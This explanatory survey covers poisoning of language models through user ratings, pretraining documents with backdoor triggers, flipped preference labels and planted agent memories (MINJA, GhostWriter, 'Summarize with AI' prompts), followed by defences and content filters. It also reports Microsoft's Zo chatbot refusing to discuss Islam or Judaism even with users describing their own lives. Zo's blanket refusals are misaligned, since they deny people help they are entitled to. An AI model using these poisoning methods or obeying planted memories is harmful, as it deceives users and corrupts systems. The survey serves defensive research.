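*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; revised version at the machine-learning conference ICLR, 2026) describes an attacker who has only the powers of an ordinary user. The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model choose at random between a true answer and a false one, and presses thumbs up when the false answer comes up. The developer later tunes the model on these ratings along with everyone else's. If the attack works, the model will prefer the false answer when other people ask the question in the normal way.

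The false answer must be neither rare nor certain. Suppose the model gives it with probability p, and let s = ln(p/(1 − p)) be its log-odds. A small increase in s raises r by 1 − p times as much, so at the start of tuning a thumbs-up pushes s upwards in proportion to 1 − p. The attacker gets to press the button only in a fraction p of the attempts. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

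p(1 − p)

The push is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 0.25, and is only about 0.01 at 1% and 99%. If the false answer comes up 1% of the time, the attacker needs about a hundred attempts to see it once. If it comes up 99% of the time, the attacker can reward it often, but tuning can hardly make it more likely. Marking down the true answer as well doubles the push, which is still largest at p = 1/2.

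Current models follow such instructions well enough. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of 150 attempts, and Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, gave it in 47%. Zephyr-7B-beta, another open model of that size, gave it in 68%. By the formula, a rate of 68% still produces 87% of the largest possible push.

Hillel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr and checked the results on Qwen. In the standard set-up, they tuned the model with KTO on 2,000 ratings, 200 from the attacker and 1,800 from UltraFeedback, a public collection of ratings on general requests. A script assembled the attacker's ratings from prepared true and false statements, so the experiment simulates a feedback log rather than using one from live conversations.

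The attacker wanted to make the model treat an invented animal as real and to spread fake financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. The attacker also wanted the model to write insecure code that connects to a website without checking its security certificate.

In a multiple-choice test with one true and one false statement about the invented animal, the untuned model chose the false one 5% of the time. After the attack it did so 51% of the time, or 65% when the attacker also added the plain question to the end of each poisoned prompt. Random guessing would give 50%, so the attack without the added question may have removed the model's preference for the true statement without creating a clear preference for the false one. The 65% result is better evidence that the model had learned the false information.

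The rate for fake news rose from 34% to 80.7%. The initial rate was high because small models often make things up when asked about markets. The rate for insecure code reached 53% in multiple-choice tests and 60% in open-ended programming tasks, where the model was not given the insecure version as an option.

The model's general ability hardly changed, as is typical of targeted damage. Its scores on TinyMMLU, a short general-knowledge exam, stayed within a few points of their earlier level.

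### Preferring an answer without giving it

The results were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 ratings, with 10%, 30% or 40% of them poisoned. The invented facts and the fake news did not carry over to open-ended questions in any of these combinations. Even in a preliminary run with a far more powerful attacker, who supplied half of 10,000 ratings, the false content appeared in only 16% of open-ended answers.

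KTO training can have a much larger effect than the user's attack achieves. When the researchers bypassed the user interface and put plain questions with approved false answers directly in the training data, 10% poisoning was enough for the model to choose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and state it in 93% of open-ended answers. The user's attack is weaker because it is indirect. Its examples reward a false answer to an odd prompt that asks for a random choice, and much of what the model learns from them seems to stay tied to that kind of prompt.

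Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something the model already does than to overturn what it has learned. A programming model's training data includes many working scripts that skip the certificate check, whereas the claim that the invented animal exists conflicts with the model's existing answer that no such species is known. They also expect that enough poisoned ratings would make the attack work as well for invented facts, but a single run that reached 16% is weak evidence for this.

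The attack had a much smaller effect under DPO than under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable. When they repeated the attack on the invented animal with the same data, they reported 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers, against 51% or 65% in multiple-choice tests under KTO. Their wording leaves it unclear whether the 11% is the rate itself or the rise over the untuned model. The experiment shows that DPO is not immune, but a developer's choice of method could matter a great deal. The researchers tried to match the two methods' settings, but other settings might have made DPO more vulnerable.

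Other experiments with DPO found a similar gap between preferring an answer and giving it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the attacker poisoned 10% of the comparisons and, unlike an ordinary user, could write the responses. Tuning raised the share of poisoned training pairs in which the model favoured the attacker's response from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen. Yet on new prompts, Pythia produced the response the attacker wanted only 30% of the time, and Qwen only 7%.

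The DPO formula suggests why. Suppose a false answer has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the true answer 1 in 1,000. If tuning lowers the true answer's probability to 1 in a million, the false answer becomes the more likely of the two, but the model will still almost always write something else. A test that offers only those two answers detects the change, but a user who types a question may never see it. An attacker who wants to mislead the public usually cares more about how often the model gives the false answer to open-ended questions.

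*LLM Hypnosis* did not test the attack on a commercial feedback pipeline. The researchers note that companies may have safeguards that outsiders cannot evaluate, and they contacted major providers about the weakness. A company may also discard most of its ratings, or mix them with other training data in ways that strengthen or weaken the attack.

### The number of poisoned examples and their share

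A large majority of honest users may not protect a model from an attacker. In a test with fake news, Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 honest ones. This cut the attacker's share to 1%, a tenth of that in the main experiment, but the attack's success rate in multiple-choice tests fell only from 80.7% to 73%. The researchers concluded that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share.

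Stronger evidence for this idea comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more text and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

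Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

The one-parameter spam filter helps to explain this. Honest reports about the miracle cure counteracted the attacker's, but a message that does not mention the cure has x = 0 and leaves the weight unchanged. A million such messages would make the attacker's share of the mail tiny without protecting the filter. A secret trigger phrase is an extreme case, because only the attacker uses it, so no clean document counteracts what the attacker teaches. Hillel and colleagues propose the same explanation for ratings, that honest feedback on other subjects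 does little to cancel the attacker's.

The attack's success therefore depends on the attacker's share of the ratings relevant to the same question. An obscure product may attract no honest ratings, so a few dishonest ones could dominate. On a popular subject, the attacker has to compete with everyone who rates honest answers to similar questions. The 10,000 honest ratings in the fake-news test came from a general collection, so the 73% result does not show how well the attack would work against thousands of people who rate answers about the stock market.

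Clean data can even help the attacker. In an experiment from *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists for users with other names or none, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

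Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned lists alone do not show whether the odd pattern belongs to lists of numbers in general or to Michael in particular. Adding ordinary lists makes clear that it belongs to Michael. General instructions and answers did not have this effect, and the attack needed about 500 poisoned lists regardless of the number of clean ones. The study used written training examples, not ratings, but its result suggests that a suspicious batch may look harmless when an operator tests it by training on it separately, and still do harm when combined with the rest of the data.

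General damage to a model, by contrast, depends on the share of documents that are poisoned, not just on their number. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining text at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality was roughly proportional to a power of the poisoned share. If the exponent were 2, halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter, but the actual exponent was not a whole number and changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Clean data reduce this kind of damage because they teach the skill that the poison degrades.

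The pretraining result applies only partly to ratings. Souly and colleagues did not test ratings, and their attacker wrote the exact text that the model learned to imitate. A chatbot user must first get the model to produce that text. Their attacks also relied on triggers, but a false fact is useful to an attacker only if it appears in answers to people who don't know of any trigger. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages of training, although they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

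Evidence from preference data is mixed. Clarke and colleagues note that the 2023 attack by Rando and Tramèr failed when the attacker controlled less than about 5% of the preference data. That attack aimed to plant a backdoor that would unlock harmful answers to any request, a much broader aim than one false headline. Honest ratings on unrelated subjects are probably a poor defence, but no fixed number of poisoned ratings is known to be enough however many honest ones there are, as 250 documents were in pretraining.

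It takes effort to get either web text or ratings into a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text posted in a web page's comments has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a pretraining collection. To get 250 documents in, an attacker would have to post on roughly 100,000 to a million pages, which automated commenting makes feasible. Similarly, if a developer trained on one rating in fifty, chosen at random, an attacker would have to submit about 10,000 poisoned ratings to get 200 into the data.

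### Choosing which comparisons to corrupt

An attacker with access to the stored comparisons can corrupt them more effectively than by picking at random. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) worked out how to choose which preferences to reverse when a developer uses DPO. They analysed a simplified "log-linear" model, which scores each response by a weighted sum of fixed features.

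Let v be the difference between the features of the winner and the loser, and let q be the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded preference. During training, the comparison pushes the weights towards the winner by β(1 − q)v. If the attacker swaps the winner and the loser, the comparison pushes the weights the other way by βqv. The swap therefore changes the total push by βv, whatever the value of q, so the attacker can calculate the effect of every possible swap before training starts.

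The attacker then picks a target, meaning the weights that the model should end up with. At those weights, the honest data push the model away with some total force, which Yang and colleagues write as g†. The attack succeeds exactly if the chosen swaps add up to an equal and opposite force. Since no single swap can contribute more than 2β, the attacker needs at least

‖g†‖ / (2β)

of them, where ‖g†‖ is the size of the force. This bound fits the spam-filter argument about number and share. Honest comparisons that contradict the target add to g† and make the attack more expensive, while comparisons that have no bearing on it add nothing.

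Finding the smallest set of swaps is computationally hard in general, but approximate methods can work on small problems. In one test, Yang and colleagues took 50 comparisons from a public dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, and secretly selected seven to define the target. Both of their algorithms found all seven, and the faster one took about a seventh of a millisecond. The test was built to have a solution, but many targets have none, and the paper gives conditions under which no attack with a given number of swaps can succeed.

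An attacker can also reduce the number of labels that an existing attack needs to reverse. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for a malicious annotator who can change the labels but not the responses. The method starts from any list of planned reversals and searches for a shorter one that leads to the same reward model. This often succeeds because large datasets are repetitive, so reversing a few well-chosen labels can have the same effect as reversing many others. The reduction is greatest when the dataset has far more comparisons than the reward model has features.

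Ordinary users can't carry out these attacks as described, because they see only their own comparisons and don't know the features or other people's labels. The calculations are more relevant to a labelling contractor or to someone who has broken into the database. A defender can use the calculations to see how much harm a given number of false labels could do in the worst case.

Yang, Xu and Lai used the same calculation as a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). Because a swap reverses v without changing its length, the developer can tell how much damage each comparison could do without knowing whether anyone has tampered with it. The developer then removes the K comparisons that could do the most damage, or gives them less weight. This also discards honest comparisons, including some that the model would have learned most from.

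Some attacks leave every label correct. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, attacked models that answer questions about images. They made invisible changes to training images but left the prompts, responses and preferences alone, so a reviewer who checked each comparison would have found that the better response had won. They chose the images that they calculated would push the model furthest towards the wrong answer, such as identifying Donald Trump as Joe Biden. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 98% of the time on new, unaltered images. The attacker needed the original model's weights, which are public for open models.

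## How false entries in an assistant's memory persist

A false note in an assistant's memory can affect the assistant without any training, whereas a dishonest rating affects a language model only if the developer trains on it. The note also outlasts the conversation in which the attacker planted it. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, contrasts this with prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an assistant with instructions hidden in what it reads. The effect of prompt injection usually ends with the session, but an assistant may act on a poisoned memory weeks later, when the attacker is no longer involved.

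### From note to answer

An assistant with memory writes notes, stores them, retrieves some of them later and uses them in its answers. An attacker can interfere at each step.

During a conversation or task, the assistant saves details that seem worth keeping, such as "the user prefers trains to planes". Anything it reads can influence what it saves, including web pages and emails from strangers. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identified four channels through which an attacker can get content into the memory of an agent, a language model that can use tools such as email or a database. They also found that agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit.

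The software that stores the notes may summarise them, merge them or delete old ones. This sometimes removes a false entry, but it can also make one more convincing. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which stored notes were sometimes worded more confidently than the user's original claims.

When a new question arrives, the software retrieves the few entries that seem most relevant. It typically converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the question q with each entry m:

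similarity(q, m) = E(q) · E(m) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(m)‖)

Here E(q) and E(m) are the two embeddings. The result is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The software takes the k entries with the highest scores, where k is often three to five. The formula does not measure whether an entry is true, so an attacker who can guess what people will ask can word a false entry to match.

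Finally, the software adds the retrieved entries to the model's prompt along with the question. The model tends to treat them as known facts, the user's wishes or examples of how it solved similar tasks before. Lin and colleagues cite work in which a retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instructions.

The attacker therefore needs a large share of the k retrieved entries, and the share of the whole memory hardly matters. Ten false entries among a million are 0.001% of the memory, but they can be all k of the entries retrieved for a given question.

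### Private and shared memory

A false entry in a private memory mostly endangers one user, but in a shared memory it can mislead everyone who uses it. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, has both kinds. It shares facts about a project's code with the other people on the project but ties a user's preferences to that user's account, according to the documentation for VS Code, a code editor that works with Copilot.

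Sharing one memory among users saves work, because what the assistant learns from one person's task can help with everyone else's. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) proposes such a memory and warns that it would need defences against contributors who deliberately write misleading lessons.

### Poisoning a shared memory with ordinary questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, showed that a user can poison an agent's shared memory just by asking questions. Their attack, MINJA, targets agents that store each question with the reasoning they used to answer it, and later retrieve these records as examples. The attacker wants the agent to answer questions about one thing as if they were about another. For instance, a doctor who asks for patient A's prescriptions would get patient B's.

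The attacker cannot write records directly, so they have to get the agent to write them. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under patient B. The agent includes the switch in its reasoning and stores the result. The attacker then asks again with shorter and shorter explanations, while the agent retrieves its own earlier records and copies the switch from them. The memory ends up containing normal questions paired with faulty reasoning. Because these questions resemble the ones a doctor would ask, the agent is likely to retrieve the faulty records when answering a doctor.

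Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a shopping agent, an agent that answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a medical-records agent with two databases. The agents used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each set-up, they chose nine pairs of terms to confuse. For each pair, they shuffled 15 attack questions among 50 honest ones (10 among 30 for the exam agent), then posed as the victim and asked new questions.

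On average, the agents produced the faulty reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions and 76.8% of the victim's. The rate for the victim's questions ranged from 57% on the medical database MIMIC-III to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated questions barely changed, except that the exam agent's fell by 10 percentage points.

The honest questions in these tests never mentioned the victim's term, so no honest record competed directly with the attacker's. When the researchers raised the number of honest questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III but stayed above 80% on the other medical database and for the shopping agent.

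*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a retest in which the attack succeeded much less often when the memory held relevant honest records. Against GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory, but less than 7% of the time with six honest records, two of them about the victim. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, the success rate rose to 38%, because more of the attacker's records were among them. The retest used one pair of patients and matched questions by spelling instead of meaning, so other systems may behave differently. It suggests that false claims are easiest to plant on subjects the memory contains little about.

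All of this took place in the laboratory. Dong and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT shares memories between users through its setting "Improve the model for everyone", but OpenAI describes that as a setting for training, separate from memory. MINJA is more relevant to agents that a hospital or company sets up with one memory for all its staff.

### Reaching a private memory by email

An outsider can poison a private memory if the assistant reads the user's messages. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack that arrives as an email or calendar invitation. The message might give the attacker's email address as a colleague's new one. The assistant saves the address automatically and uses it when the user later asks it to write to the colleague.

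Torres and colleagues tried 16 such scenarios on five memory systems, each with four language models, in a simulated office. The assistants stored the false information about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. The paper gives the 60% as the rate after retrieval, so the success rate from start to finish may be somewhat lower. ExpeL, which stores records of past actions and treats them as examples instead of facts, was the least vulnerable, at 28% to 63% depending on the model.

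Tools that look for prompt injection often missed the attack. When asked to check the messages, ChatGPT flagged 85% of those that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Attempts to poison memories have also appeared outside the laboratory. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompts Microsoft found asked for a summary but also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in fields that included health and finance, and one sold security products. Free software for making such buttons is available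 online.

The buttons target private memories, but one button on a popular page can reach everyone who clicks it. Microsoft counted the prompts but did not measure how many memories they changed or whether any assistant then recommended the companies. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft's example of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical.

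### Checks before writing

The simplest check is to ask the user before saving anything. According to GitHub (2026), Copilot's permission request shows whether an entry will be private or visible to everyone who contributes to the project. A user might then notice an unwanted "trusted source", but frequent requests make people more likely to approve them without reading. The security company Forcepoint proposes a more selective check that would hold a new entry for confirmation if it contradicts an existing one, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. In a shared memory, asking the person who supplied the entry gives little protection, since that person may be the attacker.

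A language model can also screen entries automatically. Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry with three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a model gives each proposed entry a score t for its type and a score o for its origin. An instruction gets t = 1, contact information 0.1 and a plain fact 0. The user's own statements get o = 1 and an untrusted email 0.2. The software then calculates a risk score

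V = t(1 − o)

and rejects the entry if V is 0.6 or more. An instruction in an untrusted email scores 0.8 and fails. A false email address from the same sender scores only 0.08, so it gets through as long as it also seems useful. This probably helps to explain why the middle level still admitted at least 70% of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini.

The strictest level checks directly whether an entry could change the assistant's behaviour harmfully, and uses a second model to look for signs that an attacker has manipulated the first. It admitted 15% of the attacks on average with three of the models, but 77% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. After the researchers added another check at retrieval, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded with the three larger models and 20% with Llama. In the memory system that the paper reports in most detail, the score for answer accuracy fell by no more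 than about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the attackers in these tests did not know about the defence.

*HEAMS* (2026) also tested checks both when memories are written and when they are retrieved, using 360 attacks of six types on a memory system called MilaMem. The share of answers that followed the poisoned memory fell from 60% to 11.39%.

Checks that use a model to judge whether a memory entry can be trusted depend heavily on which model is used. Sunil and colleagues had models give each entry a trust score, which they planned to lower as the entry aged. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 entries it assessed, which left the memory empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82 of 151, and 54 of those were poisoned. It gave all 82 the highest possible score, so a further filter on trust at retrieval would have removed none of them.

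### Source records, expiry dates and separate stores

A system can record where each entry came from and protect the record with a cryptographic signature. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, also record which older entries influenced each new one, so that information from an untrusted source stays marked as untrusted when the assistant rewrites it. Their system stopped every attack in a controlled test and added less than a millisecond per operation. But a signature proves only who wrote an entry, as *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out, and an authorised writer can still write something false, as the agent itself does in MINJA.

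Copilot's shared entries cite the code that supports them, and the assistant checks the citation before it uses an entry. GitHub (2026) planted false memories that contradicted the code, and reports that the assistant found the contradictions and corrected the entries in every test case. This works well for facts about code because the assistant can check them against the code itself, but it has no such reference for a claim that some company is the best source of financial advice.

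Copilot's project memories also expire after 28 days, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). Expiry limits how long an unnoticed false entry can do harm, but it discards useful entries too. It does little against an attacker who keeps replanting the entry or, as Dong and colleagues note, one who plants it shortly before the victim's query.

Giving each user a separate memory store prevents one user from misleading another through memory, unless the attacker takes over the victim's account. It also prevents users from learning from each other. Separate stores don't protect against GhostWriter or the "Summarize with AI" buttons, which work through content that the victim's own assistant reads.

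### Comparing entries before use

A false entry may look harmless by itself but lead the model to a different conclusion than other entries on the same subject do. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, use this difference to detect poisoning. For each question, their system retrieves several entries, four by default, and has the model reason from each one separately. It discards entries that lead to reasoning too different from the rest. It also stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson", which the agent consults before it acts.

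A-MemGuard cut the success rate of a MINJA-like attack on exam questions from 66.7% to 25.6% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66.3% to 23.3% with Llama 3.1 8B. In a medical-records test where the attacker could write to the memory directly, the success rate fell from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the retrieval method. The change in accuracy on legitimate medical questions ranged from a gain of 1.3 percentage points to a loss of 11.7.

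The comparison takes extra computation for every question, whereas a check made when an entry is written to memory runs once per entry and takes about 2 milliseconds in the system that *MEMSAD* (2026) describes.

The method works only if most of the retrieved entries are genuine. In Wei and colleagues' tests they usually were, and retrieving more entries reduced the attack's success rate from 42% with two entries to 4% with eight. If an attacker plants enough matching entries, the genuine one becomes the outlier. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails against an attack that floods the memory in this way. With a single retrieved entry there is nothing to compare, and an adaptation of A-MemGuard tested for *MemForm* (2026) skipped the check in that case.

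Some defences guarantee a mathematical limit on how often attacks succeed, but this may make them less effective in ordinary tests. *SMSR* (2026) found that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against a defence with such a guarantee, compared with 3.8% against a check without one, modelled on A-MemGuard.

### Deleting a false entry

A memory entry is a separate piece of text, so someone who finds a false one can delete it. A false training example can't be deleted from a model's weights in this way, because each example slightly changes many numbers that other examples also change. Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories and remove any they don't recognise. In Copilot's shared memory, project owners can do this for everyone.

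Deleting a false entry is not enough if the assistant has already based other entries on it. Wei and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent acts on a poisoned memory, stores the result as a success and later uses that record as another example. Lin and colleagues report on an agent that built new skills out of old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill built from them recovered more, but not all of it, even though the researchers knew exactly which skills to remove. A real operator would need records like MemLineage's to trace the derived skills.

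The operator could instead restore a copy of the whole memory from before the attack, which requires no tracing. But the operator must have a reasonable idea of when the attack began, and restoring the copy discards every honest entry since then. It may also bring back information users had asked the assistant to forget. Neither method can recall an email the assistant has already sent to the wrong address.

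## Keyword filters and filters that read context

The effects of a bad example are hard to undo after training, so it makes sense to block bad content before the system learns from it. The most familiar tool for this is the content filter, a rule or model that blocks messages based on their content. A keyword filter blocks any message that contains a listed word or phrase. A context-sensitive filter assesses the whole message and, if available, the surrounding conversation.

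Either type of filter can stop racist abuse, but many poisoned examples contain nothing offensive. The emails that ruined SpamBayes consisted of ordinary words, and the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* mostly pressed a thumbs-up button. Some hostile text is also useful for training, because a filter can learn from abusive messages that honest users correctly report.

### Three places to filter

An operator can filter user input, the data the system learns from, and the system's replies. The same filtering mistake has different consequences at each of these points.

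If a filter on incoming messages wrongly blocks one, the user gets no proper answer and usually notices. If it lets a hostile message through, the damage may still be small, because the model can decline to answer or another filter can block the reply. The filter on replies is the last check before other people see them, so when it misses an abusive reply, the operator publishes that reply under its own name, as Microsoft did with Tay.

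If a filter on training data wrongly drops a harmless message, the sender still gets an answer and the system loses one example out of perhaps millions, so a single mistake does little harm. But if the filter keeps dropping messages from the same group of people, the system learns less from them, and they have no way of knowing. A hostile message that gets through can affect the replies to other users until the operator retrains the system. Filtering the replies does not prevent this, because the system can still learn from an insult that the filter stops it from repeating.

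Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, lets its bots remember details within one conversation but requires a human supervisor to approve anything they retain for everyone. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that trolls from 4chan had tried several times to corrupt the company's bot Mitsuku and failed (*Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, 2018). Approving each new fact by hand would be far too slow for a system that learns from millions of messages a day.

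### Lists of forbidden words

A keyword filter checks each message against a list of banned words. This takes almost no time or money, and anyone who can read the list can see exactly why the filter blocked a message. But the filter ignores meaning. It would miss "Go back where you came from", which contains no word an operator would ban, and it may well block a request for help from someone who repeats the slur a stranger called them. According to Quartz, early chat-room filters turned "embarrassing" into "embarr***ing", and users who wanted to swear got round them with spellings such as "a$$h0le".

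Microsoft blocked whole subjects in Zo, the chatbot it released nine months after withdrawing Tay. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*, Zo refused to discuss Brexit or Black Lives Matter. A writer for Quartz who chatted with Zo on and off for more than a year found that it also refused to discuss Jews, Arabs, Muslims and the Middle East. Zo responded to "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy and asked what had happened, but it responded to "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" with replies such as "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion". It made plans around church on Sunday but dismissed a remark about a song played at a bar mitzvah. If the user persisted with a forbidden subject, Zo left the conversation.

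Microsoft did not publish Zo's rules, so Quartz inferred them from the bot's behaviour. Comparing replies to messages that differ by only a few words is a good way to do this, and the results strongly suggest a keyword filter. Microsoft told Quartz that it used checks and balances to protect Zo from exploitation. The blocked subjects largely matched those that trolls had used against Tay, but the filter also turned away Muslim and Jewish teenagers who mentioned their own lives. Microsoft said that Zo learned from its conversations, but if the bot ended every conversation about Islam, it would collect no good examples of such conversations to learn from.

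After Quartz asked Microsoft for comment, Zo became less abrupt about some terms. When someone mentioned Jews or Arabs, it first tried to change the subject, but it still left the conversation if they continued.

### Whose text a blocklist removes

Zo's users could see that it had rejected them, but when a keyword filter removes training data, somebody has to examine the discarded text to find out what was lost. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) did this in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* for C4, a large collection of English web pages used to train Google's T5 and other language models. C4's creators had dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, which was originally used to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

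The list reduced the collection by about 8%, from 395 million pages to 365 million. But it removed 21% of the text, probably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

The researchers also used software to estimate which variety of English each page was in. The list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The software was trained to recognise these varieties using tweets and US census data, so it must have misclassified some pages, but such errors are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were also especially likely to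 be removed. The researchers read a sample of removed pages and found that 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were harmless. They advise against using blocklists to build training collections from the web.

C4 is a fixed collection, so its creators applied the list once. An online-learning system that used the same list would lose the same kinds of text at every update.

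### Classifiers that behaved like word lists

By 2020 many platforms had replaced or supplemented their lists with classifiers, models that learn from labelled examples which messages are hostile and could in principle take account of the whole sentence. To test whether they did, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short messages for *HateCheck*, grouped into 29 tests. Eighteen tests covered different ways of expressing hate, and the other 11 used harmless messages that resembled hateful ones. Five trained annotators checked each message, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed with the intended label.

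They tested two versions of BERT, a language model that was then close to the state of the art, and two commercial products. The best performer was Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. It recognised 89.5% of the hateful messages, but passed only 48.2% of the harmless ones. Its results were worst on messages that used the vocabulary of hate for another purpose:

| Type of harmless message | Share that Perspective judged correctly |
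|---|---|
| Swearing with no hateful meaning | 98.0% |
| Slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself | 28.4% |
| Criticism of hate speech that quotes it | 15.6% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 3.8% |

The first row shows that Perspective did more than look for rude words, but it flagged slurs and hateful phrases almost regardless of the rest of the sentence. The other commercial product, SiftNinja, erred in the opposite direction. It passed 86.6% of the harmless messages but caught only 9% of the hateful ones.

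The researchers designed these messages to be difficult, so the figures are not error rates for ordinary traffic. They do show that the filter's errors silence people who object to abuse, along with the groups the abuse targets. If the same filter selects training data, that data will contain few examples of how to answer a bigot.

### How often context matters

Each HateCheck message can be judged by itself, but some messages make sense only in a conversation. "Keep the hell out" looks rude until one knows that the previous comment asked for the title of a film. To measure how often context matters, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, showed 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of annotators. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The majority verdict differed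 for 13 comments (5.2%). With context, the majority judged nine of these toxic and four harmless.

The researchers then trained several classifiers on 20,000 other comments, with and without the previous comment, and found no consistent benefit from context. When they also gave Perspective the previous comment, its score rose from 79.3 to 81.9, on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Because context changes so few verdicts, a classifier has few examples from which to learn to use it, and gains little on an average test even if it does.

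A larger follow-up supports this explanation. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) reports new labels, from annotators who could see the context, for 10,000 comments that others had already judged without it. The yes-or-no verdict stayed the same for 94.7% of them. On comments whose ratings had shifted noticeably, Perspective made smaller errors when it also received the previous comment. In this collection, context made comments seem less toxic more often than it made them seem more toxic, the reverse of the earlier result.

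Both studies used ordinary comments, whose writers mostly had no reason to hide what they meant. A malicious user can deliberately write messages that look harmless on their own, such as "I completely agree" in reply to a racist remark. The 5% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much ignoring context would weaken a filter during an attack.

### Language models as moderators

Today's language models read whole conversations as a matter of course, and many operators use them as filters. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compared 33 such systems from 17 developers. Some were "guard" models, which their developers had trained to recognise harmful text. Others were general-purpose models that the researchers simply asked for a verdict. The test of incoming messages contained 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. Three systems shared the lead, with no statistically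 significant difference in how much they detected:

| Model | Harmful requests detected | False positives | Delay per message | Cost per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (guard model) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 seconds | $0.129 |
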